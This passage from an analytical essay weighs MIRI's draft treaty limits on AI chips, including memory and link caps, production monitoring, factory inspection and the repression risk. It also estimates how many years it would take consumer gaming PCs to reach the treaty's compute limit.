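People may get around memory limits, however. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops already fit larger memory chips to gaming cards. Link limits would become less effective as researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research on distributed training. Neither measure would affect the 200 million desktop cards already in use until their owners replaced them.

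### Monitoring production

Inspectors could also track AI chips from fabrication to installation and halt production wherever tracking proved impossible, as MIRI's draft proposes. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts little effect on other products, because AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips.

That distinction is getting weaker as matrix units spread, and gaming cards can train models without high-bandwidth memory. The draft also leaves sales of non-AI chips between member states unrestricted, so its production monitoring, as written, would not slow the growth of consumer hardware. Extending the monitoring to gaming cards would mean tracking more than 70 million chips a year into shops and homes. The draft's ban on research into better ways of making AI chips might slow that growth, but it would then also slow improvements to phones and PCs, which use many of the same manufacturing processes.

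Chipmakers would object to inspectors seeing their trade secrets. The drafters cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors outside a factory weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles but did not let them go in. A chip's abilities are harder to judge from outside than a missile's size, so inspectors of chip factories would probably need more access.

A broader objection is that tracking chips and researchers would give governments tools for repression. The drafters acknowledge this risk but argue that an unrestricted race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards, which would protect people better in countries with independent courts.

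None of these measures covers the computers people already own. The MIRI authors admit that monitoring consumer computers may be impossible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that the period in which AI requires enormous computing power "won't last forever", because people could study existing models and discover more efficient methods.

An RTX 5090 running for 100 days performs about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/1,100 of MIRI's limit. If hardware improves 1.15-fold a year and methods improve 1.9-fold, then in about nine years a new gaming PC could train a model within 100 days that is as capable as one trained at that limit today, provided the model fits in its memory. If restrictions on research held the yearly gain from methods to 1.3-fold, reaching that point would take about 17 years.
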